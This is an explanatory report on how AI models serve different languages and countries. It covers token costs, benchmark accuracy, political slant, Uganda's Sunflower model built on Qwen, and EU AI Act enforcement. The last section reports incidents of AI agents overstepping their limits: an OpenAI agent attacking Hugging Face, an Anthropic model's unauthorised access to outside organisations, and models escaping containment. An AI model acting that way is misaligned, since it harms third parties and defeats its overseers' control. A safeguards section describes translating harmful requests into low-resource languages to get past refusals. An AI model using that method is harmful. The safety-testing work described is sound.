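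Once a model has learned from such text, its developer fine-tunes it on questions, instructions and preferred answers. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced who had made 3,717 public text datasets, most of them for this purpose. Datasets from organisations in North America and Europe held 93 percent of the text, while those from organisations in Africa and South America held less than 0.2 percent. The number of countries producing datasets had grown every year, but the geographic concentration had not changed significantly since 2013.

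These figures record where an organisation has its headquarters, so a Yoruba dataset from an American university counts as American. They also stop in 2024. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) later counted by language and found that English-only datasets made up 57 percent of the volume on Hugging Face, and Arabic-only datasets 0.2 percent. English-only datasets accounted for 79 percent of all downloads to date but 68 percent of those in the latest month, November 2025, which suggests that interest in other languages is growing.

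Because the biggest American developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can't tell how closely the data behind GPT or Gemini resembles any of this. Meta did publish a table of languages for Llama 2 in 2023, and English made up almost 90 percent. How a developer filters and weights the languages also matters, and the developers of one Swiss model publish these choices. *Apertus* (2025) reports that for 20 widely used languages, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the team kept only the best 10 or 33 percent of the documents in its main non-English collection. For the other languages, it took documents at random. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI does anything similar.

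### The price of a language

Developers charge by the token, and the number of tokens in a message depends on its language. A tokeniser splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, which the developer builds from sample text before training the model. Strings that are common in the sample get their own token, while the tokeniser splits rarer ones into many. GPT-5's tokeniser uses about 1.2 tokens for an average English word and nine for an Amharic one.

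Suppose a bank's customers send 1,000-token messages in English, the same message takes 2,500 tokens in another language, and each reply is as long as the message. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5's list price in November as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange costs 1.125 cents in English and about 2.8 cents in the other language. For 100,000 exchanges a month, the bank pays $1,125 in English and about $2,813 in the other language.

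*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured the ratio for 20 African languages, using sentences professionally translated from English. On GPT-5, the ratio is 1.54 for Swahili, which would make the bank's bill about $1,733, and 7.36 for Amharic, which would make it $8,280. On Google's open-weight Gemma 4, the ratio for Amharic is almost exactly the 2.5 in the invented example.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
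|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

These ratios compare tokens per word rather than tokens per message. Amharic often expresses in one word what takes English several. If the Amharic version of a message has 20 percent fewer words, the per-message ratio on GPT-5 is 5.9 instead of 7.36. For a language that uses more words than English, Somide's figure is too low.

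Long texts also fill a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones. An AI adviser for farmers that has to read weather forecasts, crop data and prices before answering would fill its window much sooner in Amharic. It would also answer more slowly, because a model generates its reply one token at a time.

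Users who can switch models can often save more by doing so than the language penalty costs them. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* found that the same English conversation cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. The penalty most affects users who need a particular expensive model, for instance because no other is good enough in their language.

### Accuracy

For years, researchers tested models in other languages by translating American exams. The best-known result, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages and found that 28 percent of the original questions required culturally specific knowledge, mostly about the United States and Europe. A model could therefore do well on such a test in Swahili while knowing very little about Tanzania.

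*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) draws on local material instead. It contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, taken from school and university exams, professional certificates and driving tests in 86 countries. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The team also translated every question into English to see whether a model's wrong answers came from missing knowledge or from weakness in the original language.

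GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into four groups by the knowledge they require. Questions in the first group, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Answers in the second depend on a country's rules, such as its speed limits. The third group covers widely documented facts about one place, such as major historical events, and the fourth covers local facts found mainly in local sources, such as details of a regional dish or musical instrument. The model agreed with human annotators on 76 percent of a sample, so the boundaries between the groups are somewhat unclear.

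| Model | All, original language | All, in English | Widely documented local facts | Facts from local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 58.3% | 59.1% | 66.9% | 43.0% |
| Apertus-70B | 38.5% | 43.9% | 45.1% | 32.2% |

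(The last two columns are for questions in the original language.)

The best models did better in the original languages than in English, which would have been surprising a few years ago. Part of this advantage is probably an artefact. GPT-5.5 produced the English versions without a full human check, and Gemini did 5.6 points better in the original languages even on questions with the same answer everywhere, where local wording shouldn't help. Its advantage was 11.9 points on facts from local sources, so perhaps half of that reflects knowledge that a model finds more easily in the language it was written in. Most of the smaller open models still did better in English, some by a wide margin.

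Even the leading models are weaker on local knowledge. The four commercial models in the test, including a smaller version of GPT-5.4, scored an average of 14.5 points lower on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. Gaps in knowledge also cluster in certain countries. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions about particular places on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6 percent of the total, and among countries with many questions, their share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria.

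An average over 91 languages can also mislead a buyer. Gemini had the highest overall score but came first in only 55 languages. In most of the other 36, its deficit could be due to chance, but in eight it was statistically significant. A ministry in Addis Ababa would benefit from testing the models in Oromo, the language in which their ranking differed most from the overall one.

Choosing one of four answers on a multiple-choice test is easier than writing a letter or an explanation. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the two English versions. The less text a language had in Common Crawl, the more meaning the models lost. The correlation between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86. Newer models have narrowed the gap between languages,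 but it is still large.

The same researchers asked linguists for sentences that would trick a model into missing a grammatical error or flagging one that wasn't there. Even the best model judged only about two-thirds of them correctly, and models missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. The linguists chose the sentences for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model to proofread a Finnish contract just because it writes Finnish well.

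### Values

The World Values Survey has asked people in about a hundred countries what they think of religion, family, authority and other subjects. Researchers put some of the same questions to models and look for the country whose people answer most similarly. In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues at Cornell compared five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. All five gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When asked to answer as a person from a given country, the later models came closer to that country's real answers in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

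The comparison included no models built outside the United States, so it can't show whether the models have American values because Americans built them. A developer in Lagos who trained on the same largely English web pages might get much the same result. Okolo and Raji cite the Cornell work for a different explanation, that poor infrastructure makes local data hard to collect, so the models underrepresent local values.

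*Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, casts doubt on measurements of models' cultural values. Changing the format of the questions, such as the order of the options, changed the models' apparent culture, though it would not usually change a person's views. A model's agreement with a country on some topics did not predict its agreement on others, and instructions to answer as a member of a culture had erratic effects. A model's place on a cultural map may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the advice the model would give a user in Cairo.

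One company's values could plausibly spread through training data to models made elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found that AI-generated text was the fastest-growing source in public fine-tuning datasets, and that OpenAI's models had produced much of it. A developer in Europe or Africa who uses those datasets teaches a new model to answer like ChatGPT.

### Political content

The effect of a developer's country is clearest in models' answers about Chinese politics. Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so the answers came from the models' weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. CAISI is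 part of a government that is competing with China, but others have found the same pattern.

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published a more careful test in 2026. They asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. One possible cause is that they learned from the Chinese internet, which is censored. But the difference persisted in English, where the models had a much wider range of sources to learn from. This suggests that the developers deliberately trained the models to respond this way. A company in Nairobi that trained a model on the same web pages would have no reason to do the same.

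American models also have political leanings, though no law prescribes them. Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University asked models from several regions to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed the moral judgements in the answers. The judgements differed between regions, but also between American companies, and a single model's judgements differed between languages. A foreign buyer can choose between American models with different leanings, while Chinese models vary less in how they treat Tiananmen Square.

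Users can remove some of this slant from an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about topics sensitive in China. A government could do the same with a Chinese model for its schools if it had people who could find the slanted answers. With a closed model, it would have to rely on instructions to the model or on the developer's cooperation.

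### Safeguards in other languages

A model's safeguards may also be weaker in some languages, because developers do much of the training against harmful requests in English. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated a set of harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and GPT-4 complied with 79 percent of the requests in at least one of those languages. It complied with almost none of them in English. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since.

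In 2025, the international network of government testing bodies ran the broadest official test of how well models' safeguards hold up in different languages. Singapore's institute led it, and Kenya, Japan, South Korea, France and Britain were among the participants. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. The results varied with the language and the type of harm.

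The participants also compared an AI model's judgements of the answers with human ones, and the AI judge's reliability varied between languages too. An automated judge that misreads Telugu could pass a harmful answer or report a problem that doesn't exist, so a government that wants to test cheaply still has to pay people who speak the language. Results from two open-weight models are also weak evidence about the safeguards on Fable or GPT. But the exercise included Kenya in the testing, which the British and American assessments of Kimi did not.

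### How much depends on the developer's country

If American and Chinese ownership caused the gaps in language and local knowledge, models from other countries should have smaller ones. Romanou and colleagues tested models of about eight billion parameters from five countries, so their results allow a rough check.

| Model | Developer's country | All questions, original language | Facts from local sources |
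|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | United States | 34.7% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B | France | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Apertus-8B | Switzerland | 38.0% | 32.5% |
| Aya Expanse-8B | Canada | 39.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B | China | 54.5% | 38.8% |

Apertus and Aya, whose developers set out to serve many languages, did only slightly better than Llama. Qwen was far ahead overall, but its lead over Aya shrank from 15 points to less than four on facts from local sources, where all five models did badly. The models are hard to compare fairly because they date from 2023 to 2025 and their developers had very different amounts of compute. None is close to the frontier, and none is African. Still, there is no sign here that developers outside the United States and China avoid the problem.

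The translation results also support this. A correlation of 0.86 means that about three-quarters of the variation between languages is associated with the amount of web text (0.86² ≈ 0.74). Scarcity probably explains no more than that, because developers also put more work into languages with many pages, and some languages are further from English. A European company that wanted to serve Kinyarwanda speakers would face the same shortage, because the language makes up only 0.003 percent of the crawl.

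How many tokens a language needs depends heavily on the developer's decisions but not on the developer's nationality. Google and OpenAI are both American, yet the penalty for Amharic is three times as high on GPT-5 as on Gemma 4. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's tokenisers used at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character as they did for English, even in the worst-served languages, while those of Nvidia and the French company Mistral used 10 to 13 times as many for the same languages. For N'Ko, all four tokenisers in Somide's comparison did about equally badly, presumably because their developers had hardly any N'Ko text to build a vocabulary from. Even a locally designed tokeniser may not help much. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) describes a prototype built for French that did no better than rivals with vocabularies of similar size.

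*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that Persian is short of annotation rather than raw text. Annotation here means examples that people have labelled or corrected for training and testing. The paper reports that Persian had slightly more pages than Arabic in the crawl of July 2026, 0.70 percent against 0.65. A government can pay for annotation much sooner than it can fill the web with new pages. Crawlers also miss much existing writing and speech, such as court records, radio archives and old newspapers. A developer in Accra might get hold of these more easily than one in San Francisco, which is probably the best reason to expect a local model to do better.

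### A say in the design

Burkert and colleagues place Korean and Arabic in their top tier of languages because every major frontier developer gives them dedicated training and testing. Czech and Indonesian rank lower, although they have more pages in the crawl. Dedicated training and testing can make up for scarce text, and companies choose which languages receive them with their own customers in mind. Indonesian's 200 million speakers can raise their language's ranking only as customers.

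The people who might argue for other languages inside the companies often work outside their home countries. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top AI researchers work abroad, with the United States attracting the largest share. A Nigerian engineer at Google may well improve how the company's models handle Hausa, but that does not give Nigeria a role in Google's decisions. Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell's Global AI Initiative, complains more broadly in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has "little say" in how companies build and test the technology.

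Outsiders have some influence through testing. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and SomosNLP, its counterpart for Spanish, helped Romanou and colleagues find people to contribute exam questions. Developers like to do well on public tests, so a good test in Hausa may get them to work on Hausa. But a company can ignore a test it does badly on. Researchers who want to decide which languages come first have to train their own model. Few can afford to train one from scratch, so most start with the weights of a foreign model.

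## Sunflower in Uganda and other local models built on foreign ones

Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, built its Sunflower model on Qwen 3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. Sunflower translates between English and the about 40 languages spoken in Uganda, answers questions, and gives farmers weather forecasts and advice. *Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages* (Amonimo, 2025) reports that Uganda's ICT ministry unveiled Sunflower in October 2025.

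### How Sunbird made the model

Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher who led the project, first tried several Chinese and American models. He found that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt, according to *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The team then needed text, and the web had little of it. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how they combined existing web pages and translated sentences with Bible verses in 28 languages, some in archaic forms. They also scanned textbooks, dictionaries and out-of-print books. A local radio station, Simba FM, provided talk shows, and the team transcribed more than 500 hours of them with a speech-recognition model it had trained on ten Ugandan languages. For languages with very little text, the team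 produced more by machine-translating English sentences. After removing duplicates, it had about 750 million characters.

The team trained Qwen further in three stages. The first used all this text to teach it vocabulary, grammar and facts about the region. The second used a few thousand sample requests with good replies, mostly translations. The model then translated well but was a poor assistant, because it invented facts and sometimes repeated one word endlessly. To fix this, the third stage used pairs of answers, with the better one marked. One pair taught it that the king of Buganda is called the Kabaka, not the Mwami.

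Akera and colleagues report the computing time for the first stage but no total cost in dollars. The larger version of Sunflower, with 32 billion parameters, took eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the smaller one, with 14 billion, took six hours on four. That makes 88 chip-hours, or $264 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, not counting the later stages and failed attempts.

Training a model from scratch would have cost Sunbird far more. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens. The Ugandan text comes to 250 million tokens, at roughly three characters per token, so Alibaba used about 144,000 times as much. If computing time grows in proportion, Sunbird would have needed about nine million chip-hours for the larger model, or $28 million.

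Sunbird probably spent more on people than on chips. It had professionals translate 25,000 sentences into three more languages. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents per sentence, that alone would cost $37,500. The money for the project came from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and IDRC, a Canadian government agency for development research.

### How well it works

The team tested the model on 100 English sentences about everyday matters such as banking, health and farming, which professional translators had translated into each of 31 languages. The team scored the models with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a machine's translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score for translations into and out of English.

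| Language | Sunflower 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Luganda | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Acholi | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Lugbara | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Pokot | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| All 31 languages | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages. It was far ahead in Lugbara, but Google's Gemini was slightly better in Luganda, the most widely spoken language in Uganda. All the models did poorly in Pokot. Headlines about Sunflower beating ChatGPT refer to GPT-4o, which was 17 months old at the time, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

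The extra training roughly doubled Qwen's translation score, from 0.19 to 0.40, but improved its general knowledge less. On multiple-choice exam questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the original Qwen scored 28 percent, barely better than guessing, while Sunflower scored 42 percent and GPT-4o scored 65. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 scored 43 percent with no Ugandan training, and its chrF score was slightly higher than Qwen's before the extra training. These figures make the choice of Qwen look less obvious than the press accounts do, but they don't show that Gemma would have made a better Sunflower, because a model can start ahead and gain less from training.

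Volunteers also found that Sunflower didn't understand slang and would answer questions about people who didn't exist. It had been trained on little text in Dopadhola, and when volunteers used that language, it sometimes replied in Acholi, a related one.

### Why Sunbird turned to Gemma

Sunbird used Google's Gemma for some of its newer work. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives practical reasons. The small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they need less computing power to run, fit on a phone and can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI, gives a political reason instead. Sunflower's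 developers chose a Google model for another project because Sunflower had given answers favourable to Beijing and avoided some sensitive questions.

Both reasons may have played a part, but Sunbird kept building on Qwen, which suggests that Qwen's politics were not the deciding factor. In 2026 it published previews of two new models. *Sunflower Qwen3.5 9B* handles text in 67 African languages, and *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B* handles text and speech in 69.

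Sunbird tested both versions on the same translations. Averaged over the test's 69 languages (including French, for reference), the Qwen version scores 0.42 and the Gemma version 0.34. Qwen is ahead in every language except Nigerian Pidgin. But the Gemma version is only about half the size, and it can take speech as input. To build an earlier speech model, *Sunflower-Speech*, Sunbird had to attach a separate audio system to the 32-billion-parameter Sunflower, which is far too big for a phone.

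The new model still recognises speech poorly. Across 51 languages it gets about 47 percent of words wrong, counting those it misses or adds. The error rate is 16 percent for Swahili but 50 percent for Luganda, so a farmer who asks about fertiliser in Luganda may get a fluent answer to a different question.

Another Ugandan group, Crane AI Labs, chose Gemma for a similar reason. It adapted a one-billion-parameter version to Swahili and runs it on users' phones, so there is no cloud bill. One of its founders puts the cost of each answer at "close to zero", according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, which is also an advertisement for Gemma.

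### Singapore and Latin America

SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese, has changed base models more often. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023. It built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen 3. The work is part of a national programme for which Singapore announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) in 2023.

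Latam-GPT had much less money, about $550,000. Most of it came from the regional development bank CAF and the budget of Cenia, Chile's national AI centre. Cenia coordinated the project with institutions across Latin America and launched the model in February 2026. The team started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and used Amazon's cloud to train it further on regional text, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese.

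A few groups still train models from scratch. The South African start-up Vambo AI did so with MORENA, an open-weight model for 12 African languages, English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). Vambo therefore doesn't need a foreign base model, but MORENA has only 1.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the larger Sunflower model. InkubaLM, an earlier African model trained from scratch, was even smaller and did no better than guessing on the exam questions Sunbird used.

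### How many developers build on Qwen

Sunflower is one of many models derived from Qwen. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba puts the total number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports over three billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in the summer of 2025.

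The number of derivatives is a poor measure of a model's use, because a derivative can be anything from a national language model to a compressed copy made in an afternoon. The third-largest source on Hugging Face's list is an account that republishes other people's models in more convenient formats. Download counts are no better. Sunbird's two previews were each downloaded about 400 times in a month, but one copy could serve every farmer in Uganda.

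None of these figures shows how many African developers use Chinese models. The New York Times wrote of "thousands", in a passage that Human Progress reproduces. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan consultancy Qhala, believes that almost everyone building models for African languages has chosen a Chinese base, according to 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Foreign Policy article. This is an informed impression rather than a survey finding, and Crane AI Labs is an exception. The contest over which models Africans will use is at an early stage, because most Africans do not yet use generative AI of any origin. The same summary puts the share of people who do at about 23 percent in South Africa, the highest on the continent, 9 percent in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 7 percent in Rwanda.

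### Price and fit, or allegiance

Munga argues that African developers pick Qwen because China currently offers cheap models that they can alter, not because they favor China itself, and that they would switch if American companies offered something better. Munga wants Washington to compete for these users instead of concentrating on the most advanced model.

African companies' behaviour mostly fits this. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses China's GLM models for routine work such as extracting data, and Western models for complex or sensitive tasks. In Kenya, Sentai Simons spent about $25,000 on a tool that searches a million legal files with a Chinese model, and told Xinhua that using Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million. But Claude is an expensive closed model, and Gemma is also free to download, so the saving comes more from using an open model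 than from using a Chinese one.

However, governments influence both price and fit. allAfrica reports that China promotes its models in Africa with training, technical help and sometimes free computing power, so a developer with no opinion of the Chinese government may still choose Qwen because of its policies. Political content can also affect how well a model fits. A company that makes a history tutor has to care what Qwen says about Xi Jinping, though one that scans invoices doesn't.

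Munga's article also makes a common error when it describes users running an open-weight model "with its full training data". Developers who publish a model's weights normally don't publish its training data. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) points out that only an open-source release includes that data. Qwen's releases don't, so Sunbird can't look up how much Luganda text Alibaba used or find the documents behind a slanted answer.

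### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

The Ugandan text says very little about China and amounts to less than 0.001% of the data Qwen had already been trained on. Sunflower's answers about China therefore come mostly from Alibaba's training. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested the model in Luganda soon after its launch, asking each question three times. It found some answers balanced, including those on Taiwan's history. But other answers called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics, denied that Xi is a dictator and presented Chinese competition with Ugandan businesses in a positive light.

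Sunbird could correct this with the method it used for the king of Buganda, if someone wrote the pairs of answers. Fine-tuning can also introduce a new slant. Uganda's members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest of any legislators in the world. According to China Media Project, Qwen readily mentions the public anger about this, whereas Sunflower attributed the salaries to the members' hard work and the need to attract talent. The Ugandan government was Sunbird's partner and may have influenced the answer. It is also possible that the training data contained little about the subject in Luganda and the model made up something plausible. Three answers per question are too few to determine the cause, but Alibaba is not an obvious source of this slant.

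Fine-tuning also usually keeps the base model's tokeniser, so some languages still take more tokens than others to express the same text. AI Singapore, however, enlarged SEA-LION's vocabulary so that text in scripts such as Thai would take fewer tokens.

A local developer also depends on foreign companies for the next base model. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues in an essay on open-access AI and African safety work that such reliance entrenches imbalances of power. Sunbird's experience suggests that a local developer doesn't rely very heavily on any one company. Its text and tests work with any base model, and repeating the first stage of training costs a few hundred dollars, so it could use both Alibaba's and Google's new models within a year. The limits China proposed in October would hardly affect a nine-billion-parameter model. If every foreign developer stopped publishing weights,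 Sunbird could still add languages to its existing models, but it would have no cheap way to close the gap in general knowledge, which depends mostly on the base model.

Sunbird needs American chips too, though not many. Ugandans can try a compressed version of its new model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, on the free tier of Google's cloud service Colab. The download is 7.9 gigabytes. But allAfrica notes that a bank that wants to keep customers' records on its own premises needs powerful chips, servers and people who can run them.

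### Who owns and profits from local data

Sunbird's chief executive said at the launch that big technology companies would not cover Uganda's smaller languages because there was no money in it. This is less true once somebody else has paid for the data. Sunbird publishes its models under a licence that allows commercial use, and some of its text is also public. Google or Alibaba could use that text to improve a product and sell it to Ugandans. That might count as success for a non-profit that wants people to have software in their own language, but it would be less welcome to a local company trying to make a living from the same languages.

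Foreign donors and companies pay for much of this work elsewhere as well. Whitehead's *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* (2026) reports that the two organisations are backing an effort to bring Malawi's Chichewa language into AI models. Google worked with African universities on WAXAL, a collection of recorded speech that The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as open. Google's partners own the recordings they made, but ownership brings them credit more than income because an open licence lets anyone use the recordings.

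Some communities have set stricter terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in 2018 and refused to hand it to outside companies. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that allows only uses that benefit Māori. African researchers have drafted the Nwulite Obodo licence, which lets people in developing countries use a dataset freely and asks others to negotiate something in return. Faced with such terms, a big developer may leave the language out. That would matter little to Lugbara speakers while Sunflower is much better than Gemini at their language, but it would matter more to Luganda speakers, who may already be using Gemini.

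The people who do the work do not own the result, which belongs to institutions. Sunflower drew on professional translators, volunteers who tested it and guests on radio talk shows who did not know they were helping to train a model. Frontier developers also rely on cheap labour in the region. In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer, for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. OpenAI was paying their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. A licence such as Nwulite Obodo may earn money for the university or company that holds a dataset, but the holder does not have to share it with the people who recorded, translated or labelled the material unless the contract requires it.

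## The EU AI Act and the limits of regulating foreign developers

Sunbird could train Alibaba's model on Luganda, but it could not make Alibaba test the model for dangerous abilities or disclose its training data. A government can require both by law, though a foreign developer may not comply. The European Union has no frontier developer, but its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model there. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

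### What developers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of free, open-source models are usually exempt from the documentation requirement, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

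The Act adds heavier duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. These providers must test their models, including with adversarial tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models.

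The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export rules. Sunbird started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at about 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the Act's threshold.

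Compute is only a proxy for risk, because a developer with better methods can get the same abilities with less compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 is one of these older models.

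### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers.

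A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. It must show that it complies in some other way, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), a developer may cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but only an official European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for GPAI models. Chatham House calls the Code highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

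### Powers and fines

The AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to compel them. Christoph describes three powers, which the Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

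The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with €100 million could owe 15 percent of its turnover. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at over €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3 percent ceiling to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for those failures.

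Since the fine depends on worldwide turnover, a company can't reduce it by earning little in Europe, but it may be hard to collect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but not necessarily any assets to seize. Google has offices, data centres and billions of euros of revenue in Europe, whereas a Chinese start-up that publishes weights online may have nothing there.

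### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, mostly because they had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

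The most serious inquiry concerns two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before the new powers began. The companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests in November. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

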